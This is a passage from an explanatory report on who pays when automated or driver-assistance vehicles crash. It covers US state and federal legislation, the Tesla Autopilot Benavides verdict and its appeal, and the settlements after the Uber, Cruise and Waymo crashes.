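| Tennessee, 2017 | The system, if the owner used it properly | No new claim, and a weaker one against the owner |
| Texas, 2017 | The system's owner, for traffic law only | No new claim |
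| Uniform act, 2019 | A company that has declared itself the driver | An identified company, with other claims left as they were |

None of the three states adopted anything like the British insurer's duty to pay without proof of fault.

### A model law with a declared driver

Laws that differ from state to state are awkward for vehicles that cross state lines. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft model legislation, tried to supply a common text with its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). A committee did most of the work on the act, with Bryant Walker Smith as its reporter, or academic drafter.

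The act lets a company volunteer to be the legal driver of automated vehicles. A company can declare itself an "automated driving provider" if it developed the driving system, filed a safety report on it with the federal regulator, or is registered as a vehicle or equipment manufacturer. It must state under penalty of perjury that it can carry out the role and that sufficient evidence shows its vehicles can obey the rules of the road. It then designates the vehicles it will cover. Whenever the system is driving one of them, the provider is the legal driver and gets the ticket if the car speeds. An owner can register an automated vehicle only if a provider has designated it, so a carmaker that refuses to come forward will have trouble selling cars.

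This solution is neater than Tennessee's because the legal driver is a company with assets. The provider must also appoint the state agency to receive legal papers on its behalf, so the woman with the broken leg could start her lawsuit without tracking down a firm in another state.

But the act does not require the provider to pay her. It covers licensing, registration, equipment and traffic rules, and it preserves "remedies under law other than this act". Her lawyer would surely argue that a company that has accepted the legal role of driver owes a driver's duty of care, and a court might well agree. The act leaves that question to the courts, along with some awkward cases about the moment when a human takes over.

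No state appears to have enacted the act in the seven years since the Commission approved it. Timing may be part of the reason. By 2019 more than half the states had their own statutes, and the drafters warned that some of these defined the driver in ways that might conflict with the act. To adopt it, a state would have had to revise a law that was already attracting companies, in return for uniformity with states that had not adopted it either.

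### California, step by step

Governor Jerry Brown signed California's first autonomous vehicle law on 25 September 2012, at Google's headquarters. It required manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee before testing, and required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the detailed rules. It also defined the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat was empty, whoever caused the system to engage.

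California's DMV at first required a human in every test car. It began accepting applications for driverless tests in April 2018 and gave the first permit to Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, on 30 October 2018. In June 2022 Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, became the first company allowed to charge Californians for driverless rides.

The police still had no good way to deal with a driverless car that broke a traffic rule, because a ticket for a moving violation goes to a human driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. The state legislature had passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but it did not take effect until 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)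 describes the rules that implement it. An officer who sees a driverless car commit a moving violation can now send its manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance".

The notice is an officer's record of an alleged violation, meant to bring it to the DMV's attention. The DMV's announcement describes this as letting police "cite" companies, but the notice carries no fine, unlike a ticket, which normally leads to a fine or a hearing. The DMV can then limit the size of the company's fleet, restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, or suspend a permit. For a company with hundreds of cars, a limit on the fleet could cost far more than any traffic fine.

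The notice doesn't require the company to pay anyone, however, and it doesn't establish that the company was negligent or that the car was defective. If a Waymo car ran a red light and hit the woman, she could use the violation to argue that the company had been careless, as she could have before July 2026. A jury would still have to decide whether the company owed her anything.

| Starting point | Time until notices began on 1 July 2026 |
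|---|---|
| First autonomous vehicle law, September 2012 | 13 years 9 months |
| First permit for driverless tests, October 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| First permit for paid driverless rides, June 2022 | About 4 years |

The delay counted from 2012 is the least informative, because for years afterwards every test car had a human at the wheel whom the police could ticket and a victim could sue. The relevant wait began in October 2018, when a company first had permission to run a car on public roads with no one in the driver's seat. Even the delay counted from that date measures only how long California took to give the police a form to fill in. California's statute delay passed eight years in the autumn of 2026 and has not ended.

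A victim in California had some recourse during those eight years. The state required insurance, so there was money to pay a claim, and the definition of "operator" pointed towards the company when the driver's seat was empty. AB 316, a 2025 state law on AI generally, also stops defendants from escaping a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But no California statute sets the standard for judging the driving, which is where Abraham and Rabin expected the ordinary rules to fail.

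### Three attempts in Congress

Congress could have replaced this patchwork with a single rule. The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee approved a companion bill the next month, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bills would have widened federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, in terms that the Uniform Law Commission called ambiguous. Some senators also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. A second version in 2021 also failed to pass, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

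The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) is the third version of the bill. Before selling an automated driving system, a manufacturer would have to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not present an unreasonable risk. In return, no state could ban the sale of a system that had one. States would keep their powers over traffic laws, registration and insurance.

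The bill would leave the rules on compensation almost unchanged, and it does not specify who counts as the driver. Preparing a safety case "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so the woman could still sue the manufacturer for negligence or a defect. If her lawyers could obtain the safety case, she could presumably use any gaps in it against the manufacturer.

Federal law already contains a similar clause for ordinary vehicle safety standards, but the Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that it does not protect every claim. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, including airbags, and the Court found that a lawsuit over a missing airbag conflicted with that policy. A court could in principle reach the same result for driving software if a federal standard deliberately left a design decision open.

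The arbitration dispute returned in January 2026, when consumer groups complained that a draft of the bill did nothing to stop a robotaxi company from putting an arbitration clause in its contract with riders. The clause would not normally bind a pedestrian, who has signed no contract. But a passenger who clicked "accept" in an app might have to argue the case in private, and arbitrators' decisions create no precedent.

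On 10 February 2026 a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to its parent committee (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted no, but predicted that a bipartisan law would come eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The objections concerned preemption and safety data. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) also describes resistance from unions. The bill was still in committee on 30 September 2026, the date by which it would have required a federal rule on crash data.

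Trucks came closer to a federal rule. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion roads and transit bill that includes the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the framework in detail. The framework applies to vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, large passenger vehicles and carriers of hazardous materials, so it leaves out most robotaxis.

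The BUILD America 250 Act contains the clearest statement about responsibility in any of the federal bills. The manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck would normally have to "assume and observe duties otherwise applicable to a human driver" while the system is driving. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, this makes the manufacturer the driver for liability purposes. If that reading is right, a person hit by a driverless truck could argue that a careful trucker would have driven differently, and might not need to prove that the software was defective. This would restore the ordinary negligence claim, which is cheaper to bring than a defect claim but is otherwise lost when nobody is at the wheel.

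The bill would not change strict liability or the usual defences, so a jury would still decide whether the truck had driven badly. It may also be unclear which company is the "manufacturer", because one company often installs its driving system in another company's truck.

Some members of Congress wanted to cut back liability in the same package. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would have changed existing law so that meeting a federal vehicle standard "exempts", rather than "does not exempt", a company from claims that it should have exceeded the standard. Someone hurt by a vehicle that met the federal minimum could then no longer argue that it should have been safer. A separate bill in August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), took up the same idea. Its backers,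 who include the main carmakers' association and the American Trucking Associations, object that juries have awarded damages over vehicles that fully complied with federal rules, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits* (2026).

At present this change would have a limited effect on driving software, because almost no federal standard applies to it. In the first half of 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from requirements that make no sense without a driver, such as those for windscreen wipers and brake pedals. Covington's *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026) notes that the brake standard measures stopping distance, and that NHTSA treats whether the car brakes at the right moment as a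 separate question. If Congress made the safety case a federal standard and also passed the exemption, a company might be able to defend its software by citing a safety case it had written itself.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. House leaders put off the vote on the roads bill until after the August recess, and Congress then extended the existing programmes only to 11 December (Obando 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote on 6 November that the full House had never debated the bill and was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to take over the transportation committee, wants to use the old text as a starting point, so the truck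 provisions may well return. More than 15 years after Nevada's law, the federal government still has no liability rule for automated driving.

### Whether leaving liability alone was a mistake

Defenders of the American approach would object to counting those years as a delay, and would argue that legislators did not forget about liability. Tennessee specified that existing law should govern, the uniform act preserved other remedies, and the SELF DRIVE Act would do the same. Product liability and negligence law applied from the start, and a special rule in 2011 would have been written for cars that nobody had seen in service. Smith made much the same case for existing law in 2017.

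They can also point out that America's lead over Europe in driverless taxis began in states that had no special liability rule. Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix area to the public in October 2020, when Arizona was still governing automated vehicles largely by executive order. Uncertainty about who would pay evidently did not deter the companies. This is consistent with the experience of Britain and Germany, where early liability rules did not bring driverless taxis sooner.

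Defenders of general liability law are right that relying on it did not stop deployment, but it is harder to show that it has worked for victims. The American record so far comes largely from robotaxi fleets, where one company usually develops the software and also runs the service. A victim would sue that company under almost any rule, and it can afford to pay, so these fleets are the easiest case for general law. Michigan legislated for them but not for privately owned cars. General law will be harder to apply when an owner, a carmaker and a software supplier can each blame the others, as they could after a crash in a privately owned automated car. Trucks will raise the same difficulty, and Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, found states drafting rules for them amid public wariness and litigation.

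The people with the most at stake do not seem content with the status quo either. If carmakers and truckers thought general law was working, they probably would not be asking Congress to bar a whole class of claims. The columnist Timothy Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, instead calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. That is probably too strong, since the recorded opposition in Washington and the states has at least as much to do with jobs, safety data and local control. But he is right that liability is a live political dispute. When neither side can win, the existing law stays in place whether or not anyone chose it, and what it requires has to be worked out in lawsuits against robotaxi companies.

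## Tesla Autopilot: ten years from release to a first large verdict

Lawsuits over driver assistance began years before lawsuits over robotaxis because carmakers sold these features long before driverless taxis were available. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 as a software update for existing cars. It is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Whether Tesla was liable to victims of Autopilot crashes remained unclear for years, and no jury held the company responsible for one until August 2025.

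### The crash at Key Largo

George McGee bought a Model S in early 2019, hoping its driver assistance would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo in Florida. On the night of 25 April, he was a few miles from home on a two-lane country road with Autopilot on. Tesla instructed owners in the manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car did not prevent him from using it there. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on such roads. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car kept steering.

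He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

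McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, but testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the system had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching it on again. On the night of the crash, it had locked him out once and was one chime away from doing so again. Tesla had a record of this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

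### The claims that reached the jury

Neima Benavides, who represents the dead woman's estate, sued Tesla in a Florida state court on 22 April 2021, three days before the state's two-year limit for wrongful-death claims expired. Tesla moved the case to federal court a month later. Angulo filed his own suit in August 2022, and the court joined the two cases. McGee settled with both plaintiffs separately.

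The plaintiffs made four claims against Tesla, and in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of them before trial. One alleged a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as such defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. Winning on this argument would have mattered well beyond this case, because liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. Bloom called the argument "specious". Nothing suggested that the software in McGee's car differed from what Tesla had meant to sell.

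The other dismissed claim, negligent misrepresentation, was that Tesla had carelessly made false statements about what Autopilot could do. Florida law requires the victim to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said. The defence law firm WSHB gives the related reason that Tesla did not owe them the duty this claim requires.

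The design claim survived. Under Florida law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have operated on roads it was not designed for, that it needed a better way to monitor drivers than sensing their hands on the wheel, and that the car should have braked or sounded a warning once it had detected the obstacles. General Motors already confined its comparable system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, had recommended such limits to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016.

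Tesla replied that, under industry guidance, drivers decide where to use a Level 2 feature. Tesla had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the company argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped for the side of a parked car.

The plaintiffs were weaker on causation. Their own experts accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, as other drivers had done at the same stop sign. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. Bloom still let the jury decide causation. Under Florida law, a crash can have several causes, and a manufacturer may be responsible for misuse that its design predictably encourages.

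Tesla answered the failure-to-warn claim by arguing that every driver knows it is dangerous to look away. Bloom thought the jury instead had to consider whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's own publicity made it doubtful that this was obvious. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Florida courts would class them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual contained clear warnings, and McGee's failure to read them would normally defeat the claim. But the manual was available only electronically, and the jury could find that Tesla had made it too hard to access.

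Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* called the underlying question, how far companies must go to make their products foolproof, an old one in product liability. This seems right, and it explains why Bloom could decide the legal issues with rules that mostly predate driver assistance.

### Disputes over the evidence

The parties fought hardest over crash data that had little to do with the junction itself. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it had none, but an outside researcher later recovered it. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), filed four weeks after the verdict, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had presented this to the jury as a cover-up, although the judge had earlier found neither bad faith nor harm to the plaintiffs' case. In October 2025, however, Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate"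 violations over the data, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The sanction weakens Tesla's complaint about the trial, but it doesn't show that the design caused the crash.

Tesla also objected to the use of statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, as evidence. Bloom admitted his statements about Autopilot in general, because they could help show what an ordinary consumer expected, but excluded his predictions about full autonomy. Tesla says the plaintiffs ignored that limit. McGee testified that Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase. At the end of the evidence, Bloom ruled that the jury could not use them to justify punitive damages.

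The jury also heard about other Autopilot crashes. Bloom told jurors to treat these only as evidence that Tesla knew about such crashes, not to infer that a defect had caused them. Tesla argued that, under federal appeals court rulings, a jury may hear about other crashes only if they resemble the one at trial much more closely than these did. This may be one of Tesla's better grounds for a new trial, because it depends on a rule of evidence rather than on the jury's view of the facts.

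### How 33% became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Florida juries can assign fault to someone who has already settled, and a defendant normally pays compensation only for its own share. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those from Benavides's death at $59 million, a total of $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was therefore $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate, or about $42.6 million.

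McGee was responsible for the other $86 million. The plaintiffs can't collect it from Tesla, so they get only what McGee agreed to pay in his own settlement. Dividing fault this way can leave victims without full compensation, because drivers rarely have that much money. In an unrelated case about a Tesla crash that killed two teenagers, the court cut a jury's $10.5 million award to $105,000 because Tesla's share of the fault was 1%, as Chiem (2023) reported in *Tesla Rips 11th Circ. Retrial Bid Over Teens' Deadly Crash*.

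The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, against Tesla alone. As a result, Tesla owed about three-quarters of all the money the jury awarded, although it had a third of the blame.

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the punitive damages stand, and they are the part of the judgment most vulnerable to challenge.

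| Possible outcome of the appeal | What Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share of compensation | $170 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as that share | $85 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

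Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator and looking at the floor. It says carmakers do not insure the public against reckless drivers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, adds that Florida law judges a 2019 car by what was possible in 2019. The features the plaintiffs wanted were not industry custom then, and some had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. The groups also argue that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

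The plaintiffs had answered much of this before the trial. They claimed that Tesla could easily have built a far less deadly car, not that it had to build a perfect one. Super Cruise showed that a carmaker could restrict driver assistance to suitable roads, and the NTSB had recommended doing so two years before the crash. The plaintiffs have the stronger argument here. Tesla objects that no car in 2019 had all the missing features together, but the plaintiffs need only one feasible change that would probably have prevented the crash. Their difficulty is showing that such a change would have done so. If Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road, McGee might have watched the road because he was doing all the steering, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. Appeal courts usually leave such judgments to the jury.

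Tesla's case against the punitive damages is stronger. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car-defect cases its courts require a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a Florida appeal court ruled in *Tesla v. Banner* that the estate of a man killed in a Model 3 on Autopilot could not seek punitive damages, because the system was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. The legal theories in that case were similar to those in *Benavides*. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that punitive damages are also inappropriate when a maker has taken steps to reduce the risk and someone else bears most of the blame.

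Bloom had declined to follow *Banner*. She noted that the Florida court had ruled at an early stage, apparently without evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it as other carmakers had. Tesla answers that if such a claim was too weak to plead, it must be too weak to prove. That follows only if the evidence was the same in both cases, which is in dispute.

Another dispute concerns how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times compensatory damages. If the court multiplies the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the punitive award is well below it. If it multiplies only Tesla's share, the cap is about $128 million and the award exceeds it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support using Tesla's share if the court does not throw out the judgment.

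Tesla's supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026, the latest public step in the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. If the parties settle first, there will probably be no ruling.

### The cases Tesla won or settled

*Benavides* was the first verdict from a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, but two state juries in California had already sided with Tesla. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb. In October a Riverside County jury rejected claims over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Tesla disputed that Autopilot had been on. The plaintiffs in both cases had to show that the car had steered itself wrongly. The Florida plaintiffs could accept that McGee drove badly and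 argue that the design had encouraged him, which is probably easier to prove against a Level 2 system.

Tesla settled other cases just before trial. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Model X steered into a highway barrier in California. His family settled with Tesla in April 2024 on confidential terms.

In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a February 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a Californian motorway. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injured his brother. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) covers the settlement in English, and 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives a fuller account. It describes a May 2025 ruling that let the family argue that the name "Autopilot" and Musk's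 statements had fraudulently misled buyers. This claim, based on reliance, was open to a Tesla owner's family but not to bystanders like Benavides and Angulo. According to the report, the ruling led to the settlement, though more than a year passed between the two.

| Case | Crash | Filing | Outcome | Claim delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | March 2018 | 2019 | Settled, April 2024 | 6 years |
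| Benavides and Angulo | April 2019 | April 2021 and August 2022 | Verdict against Tesla, August 2025; appeal pending | More than 7 years 7 months |
| Lee | June 2019 | 2020 | Verdict for Tesla, October 2023 | 4 years 4 months |
| Hsu | July 2019 | 2020 | Verdict for Tesla, April 2023 | 3 years 9 months |
| Mendoza | February 2023 | 2024 | Settled, September 2026 | 3 years 6 months |

The delays for Lee and Hsu end at the jury's verdict. Another settlement, in June 2026, was apparently the first over a pedestrian killed by a Tesla with "Full Self-Driving" engaged. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is also a Level 2 system. Tesla first gave it to customers in October 2020, so the claim delay was under five years and eight months.

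Tesla has settled several pending cases since losing in Florida, according to 凤凰网. If the verdict encouraged these settlements, it may be getting later victims money sooner. But each settlement also removes a case that could have reached an appeals court. Settling also distorts the record of verdicts, because Tesla can take the cases it expects to win to trial and pay to end the others. Two wins and one loss are therefore weak evidence of how often Autopilot has been at fault. Electrek estimates that plaintiffs are seeking up to $14.5 billion from Tesla, a figure that doesn't indicate how much they will receive.

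### Nine years and nine months

The first verdict for a plaintiff came about nine years and nine months after Autopilot's release in October 2015. The Key Largo crash happened about three and a half years after the release, the estate sued two years later, and the jury decided the case four and a quarter years after that. A trial of the Huang case would have tested Tesla's liability 16 months sooner.

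The verdict is not a precedent, and Bloom's rulings do not bind other judges, even those in the same courthouse. *Banner* appears to be the only appeal ruling on Tesla's liability for Autopilot. It came nine years and four months after the release and concerns only punitive damages. Florida's trial courts must follow it unless another of the state's appeal courts disagrees. The precedent delay has passed 11 years and is still running on the central question of when a maker must pay for a crash that an inattentive driver could have avoided.

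The Eleventh Circuit is applying Florida's product liability law, which only Florida's own courts can interpret definitively. Federal trial judges in the region would follow its decision, but a state judge in Miami could depart from it. The Eleventh Circuit can instead ask the Florida Supreme Court to interpret the law, which would produce a firmer answer but take longer. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* describes a separate Tesla appeal in California. That appeal concerns buyers who say Tesla's advertising misled them, and it will not decide who pays for a crash.

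The Florida legislature may act first. Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

A Florida lawyer can now give the victim of an Autopilot crash better advice than in 2018. The victim can sue Tesla as well as the driver, and the design and warning claims can reach a jury if the victim has experts and the car's data. But the lawyer can't say whether the appeal court will find that evidence sufficient, or what share of the fault a jury will assign to Tesla. The verdict also gives little guidance on cars that nobody has to supervise. The jury could assign two-thirds of the fault to McGee because he was still responsible for watching the road, and in a crash with no human driver nobody has that responsibility.

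### Whether dividing the fault worked as intended

*Benavides* can be seen as a success for the old rules. Florida adopted comparative fault, the division of blame by percentage, in 1973, and a jury with no special training used it to reach a plausible answer about a technology that did not exist then. McGee bore most of the blame because he was driving, and Tesla bore some because its design had encouraged him to stop paying attention. No legislature had to decide in advance how much attention a driver must pay when the car steers itself. The long wait was also partly ordinary, since complex product cases are slow even when the product is simple.

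This is a fair defence of the method, and it is hard to name a rule that would have treated these two defendants better. But the delay can't be separated from the result, because dividing fault case by case gives guidance only once there are enough cases. A lawyer can't tell from the 33% share the Key Largo jury gave Tesla whether the next jury will choose 5% or 60%. Insurers and carmakers learn what to expect from a run of verdicts, and in a decade Autopilot cases have produced only three public ones, two of which assigned Tesla no fault. Private settlements have kept the number low.

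By the time the jury ruled on Autopilot's 2019 design in 2025, Tesla had changed the software. In December 2023, more than four years after the crash and under pressure from the federal regulator, Tesla recalled its cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It still did not restrict the system to the roads it was designed for, and the regulator later opened a new investigation after 20 further crashes. Tesla's lawyers will no doubt argue that the verdict does not apply to crashes involving the newer software.

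## Driverless crashes: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Companies testing and running fleets of self-driving cars have mostly settled quickly and privately with the people they injured. Uber settled over a death in 11 days. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise settled two injury cases in less than eight months each. Waymo is still contesting a suit by an injured cyclist, and no court appears to have decided what a victim must prove when the car has no driver.

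### Uber: a death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The software was driving the car at about 40 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, was at the wheel but looking down. According to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*, the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away, but had not determined that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", as Fortune (2019) reported, and relied on the test driver to intervene.

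On 29 March the family's lawyer announced a settlement without giving its terms. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, pointed out that Uber had avoided a possible court precedent on liability for autonomous vehicles. The case might not have produced a useful precedent, though, because a court could have decided it without asking how good the software was. Herzberg's family had an ordinary negligence claim against an inattentive driver, and an employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work.

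The criminal case took much longer. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision to Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter of 4 March 2019 that gave no reasons. She sent the question of Vasquez's guilt back to Maricopa and recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat should have seen. The decision is weak evidence of whether Uber would have lost a civil suit, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

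Vasquez first faced a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The family's claim had ended in 11 days, but the prosecution took five years and four months. Vasquez, the test driver, was the only person a court held responsible, and no court examined Uber's decision to disable the braking.

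### Cruise: a motorcyclist and a pedestrian

In December 2017 a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt that General Motors was testing through Cruise collided with the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson in San Francisco. In his complaint, quoted by Lemberg Law, a firm that represents injured people, Nilsson said that the human in the driving seat had told the car to change lanes, and that when he rode forward into the space it was leaving, it "suddenly veered back" and knocked him down. GM blamed Nilsson in its accident report, saying he had been riding between two lanes of traffic, moved into the Bolt's lane and brushed the side of the car, according to Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018).

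Nilsson sued GM in federal court in January 2018, claiming negligence but not a software defect. He argued that GM had a duty to make its car obey traffic laws, and breached that duty because the car "drove in such a negligent manner" that it hit him. In effect, Nilsson treated the car as a driver and GM as the party responsible for its driving. GM could have asked the judge to rule that a car can't be negligent, and the ruling would have been the first of its kind. Instead, the two sides told the court at the end of May that they had settled, Insurance Journal (2018) reported. The terms are secret, and the planned form of dismissal would prevent Nilsson from suing again.

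The other case was far more serious. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat, and fled. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her. It then pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a collision, dragging her 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. Cruise told California regulators about the collision but left out the dragging, according to InsideEVs' *GM’s Cruise Robotaxi Unit Wants To Settle Its California Crash Probe*.

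| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 8 November 2023 | Cruise recalls all 950 of its cars to change the software |
| January 2024 | Cruise publishes its lawyers' report on its dealings with regulators |
| By mid-May 2024 | Cruise settles with the pedestrian |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, fines Cruise $112,500 |
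| 30 September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits submitting a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |

Cruise paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in a settlement. Welch (2024), in *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement*, dated the agreement to "earlier this year", while The Washington Post's *Cruise settles with person dragged under one of its robotaxis* (2024) placed it in the week of its report. On either account, she waited less than seven and a half months. The three penalties against Cruise total about $2.1 million, all for withholding information and none for the injury.

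A trial would probably have treated the two parts of the crash differently. Cruise had a reasonable defence for the first impact, because even a careful human might not have stopped in time when another car threw someone into the road. It had almost no defence for the dragging, because a careful driver who has just run somebody over does not drive off with the person still under the car. Krisher (2023) reported that after the recall Cruise's cars would stay still in a similar situation, so a safer design was clearly possible. California courts normally exclude evidence of such later repairs from negligence trials, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a victim may use it to prove strict product liability. The product claim against Cruise would have been unusually easy to prove.

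### Waymo: who pays in ordinary claims

Waymo runs the largest American driverless fleet, and many crashes involving its cars raise no new legal question. On 16 November 2026 a speeding car hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Three people went to hospital. Anyone in the stationary cars would have an ordinary claim against the driver who hit them, with the usual risk that the driver's insurance won't cover the full claim.

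When a Waymo is at fault, the injured person claims from the company, which in practice means negotiating with it or its insurer. California lawyers seem confident about this. The injury lawyer Sweat (2026) writes in *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles* that responsibility generally shifts to the company that owns and operates the vehicle and to the maker of its driving system. Waymo is both, so the victim doesn't have to choose between them. Lawyers are less sure what the victim has to prove. McGraw Hill's teaching note *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) lists both negligence and product liability as likely claims.

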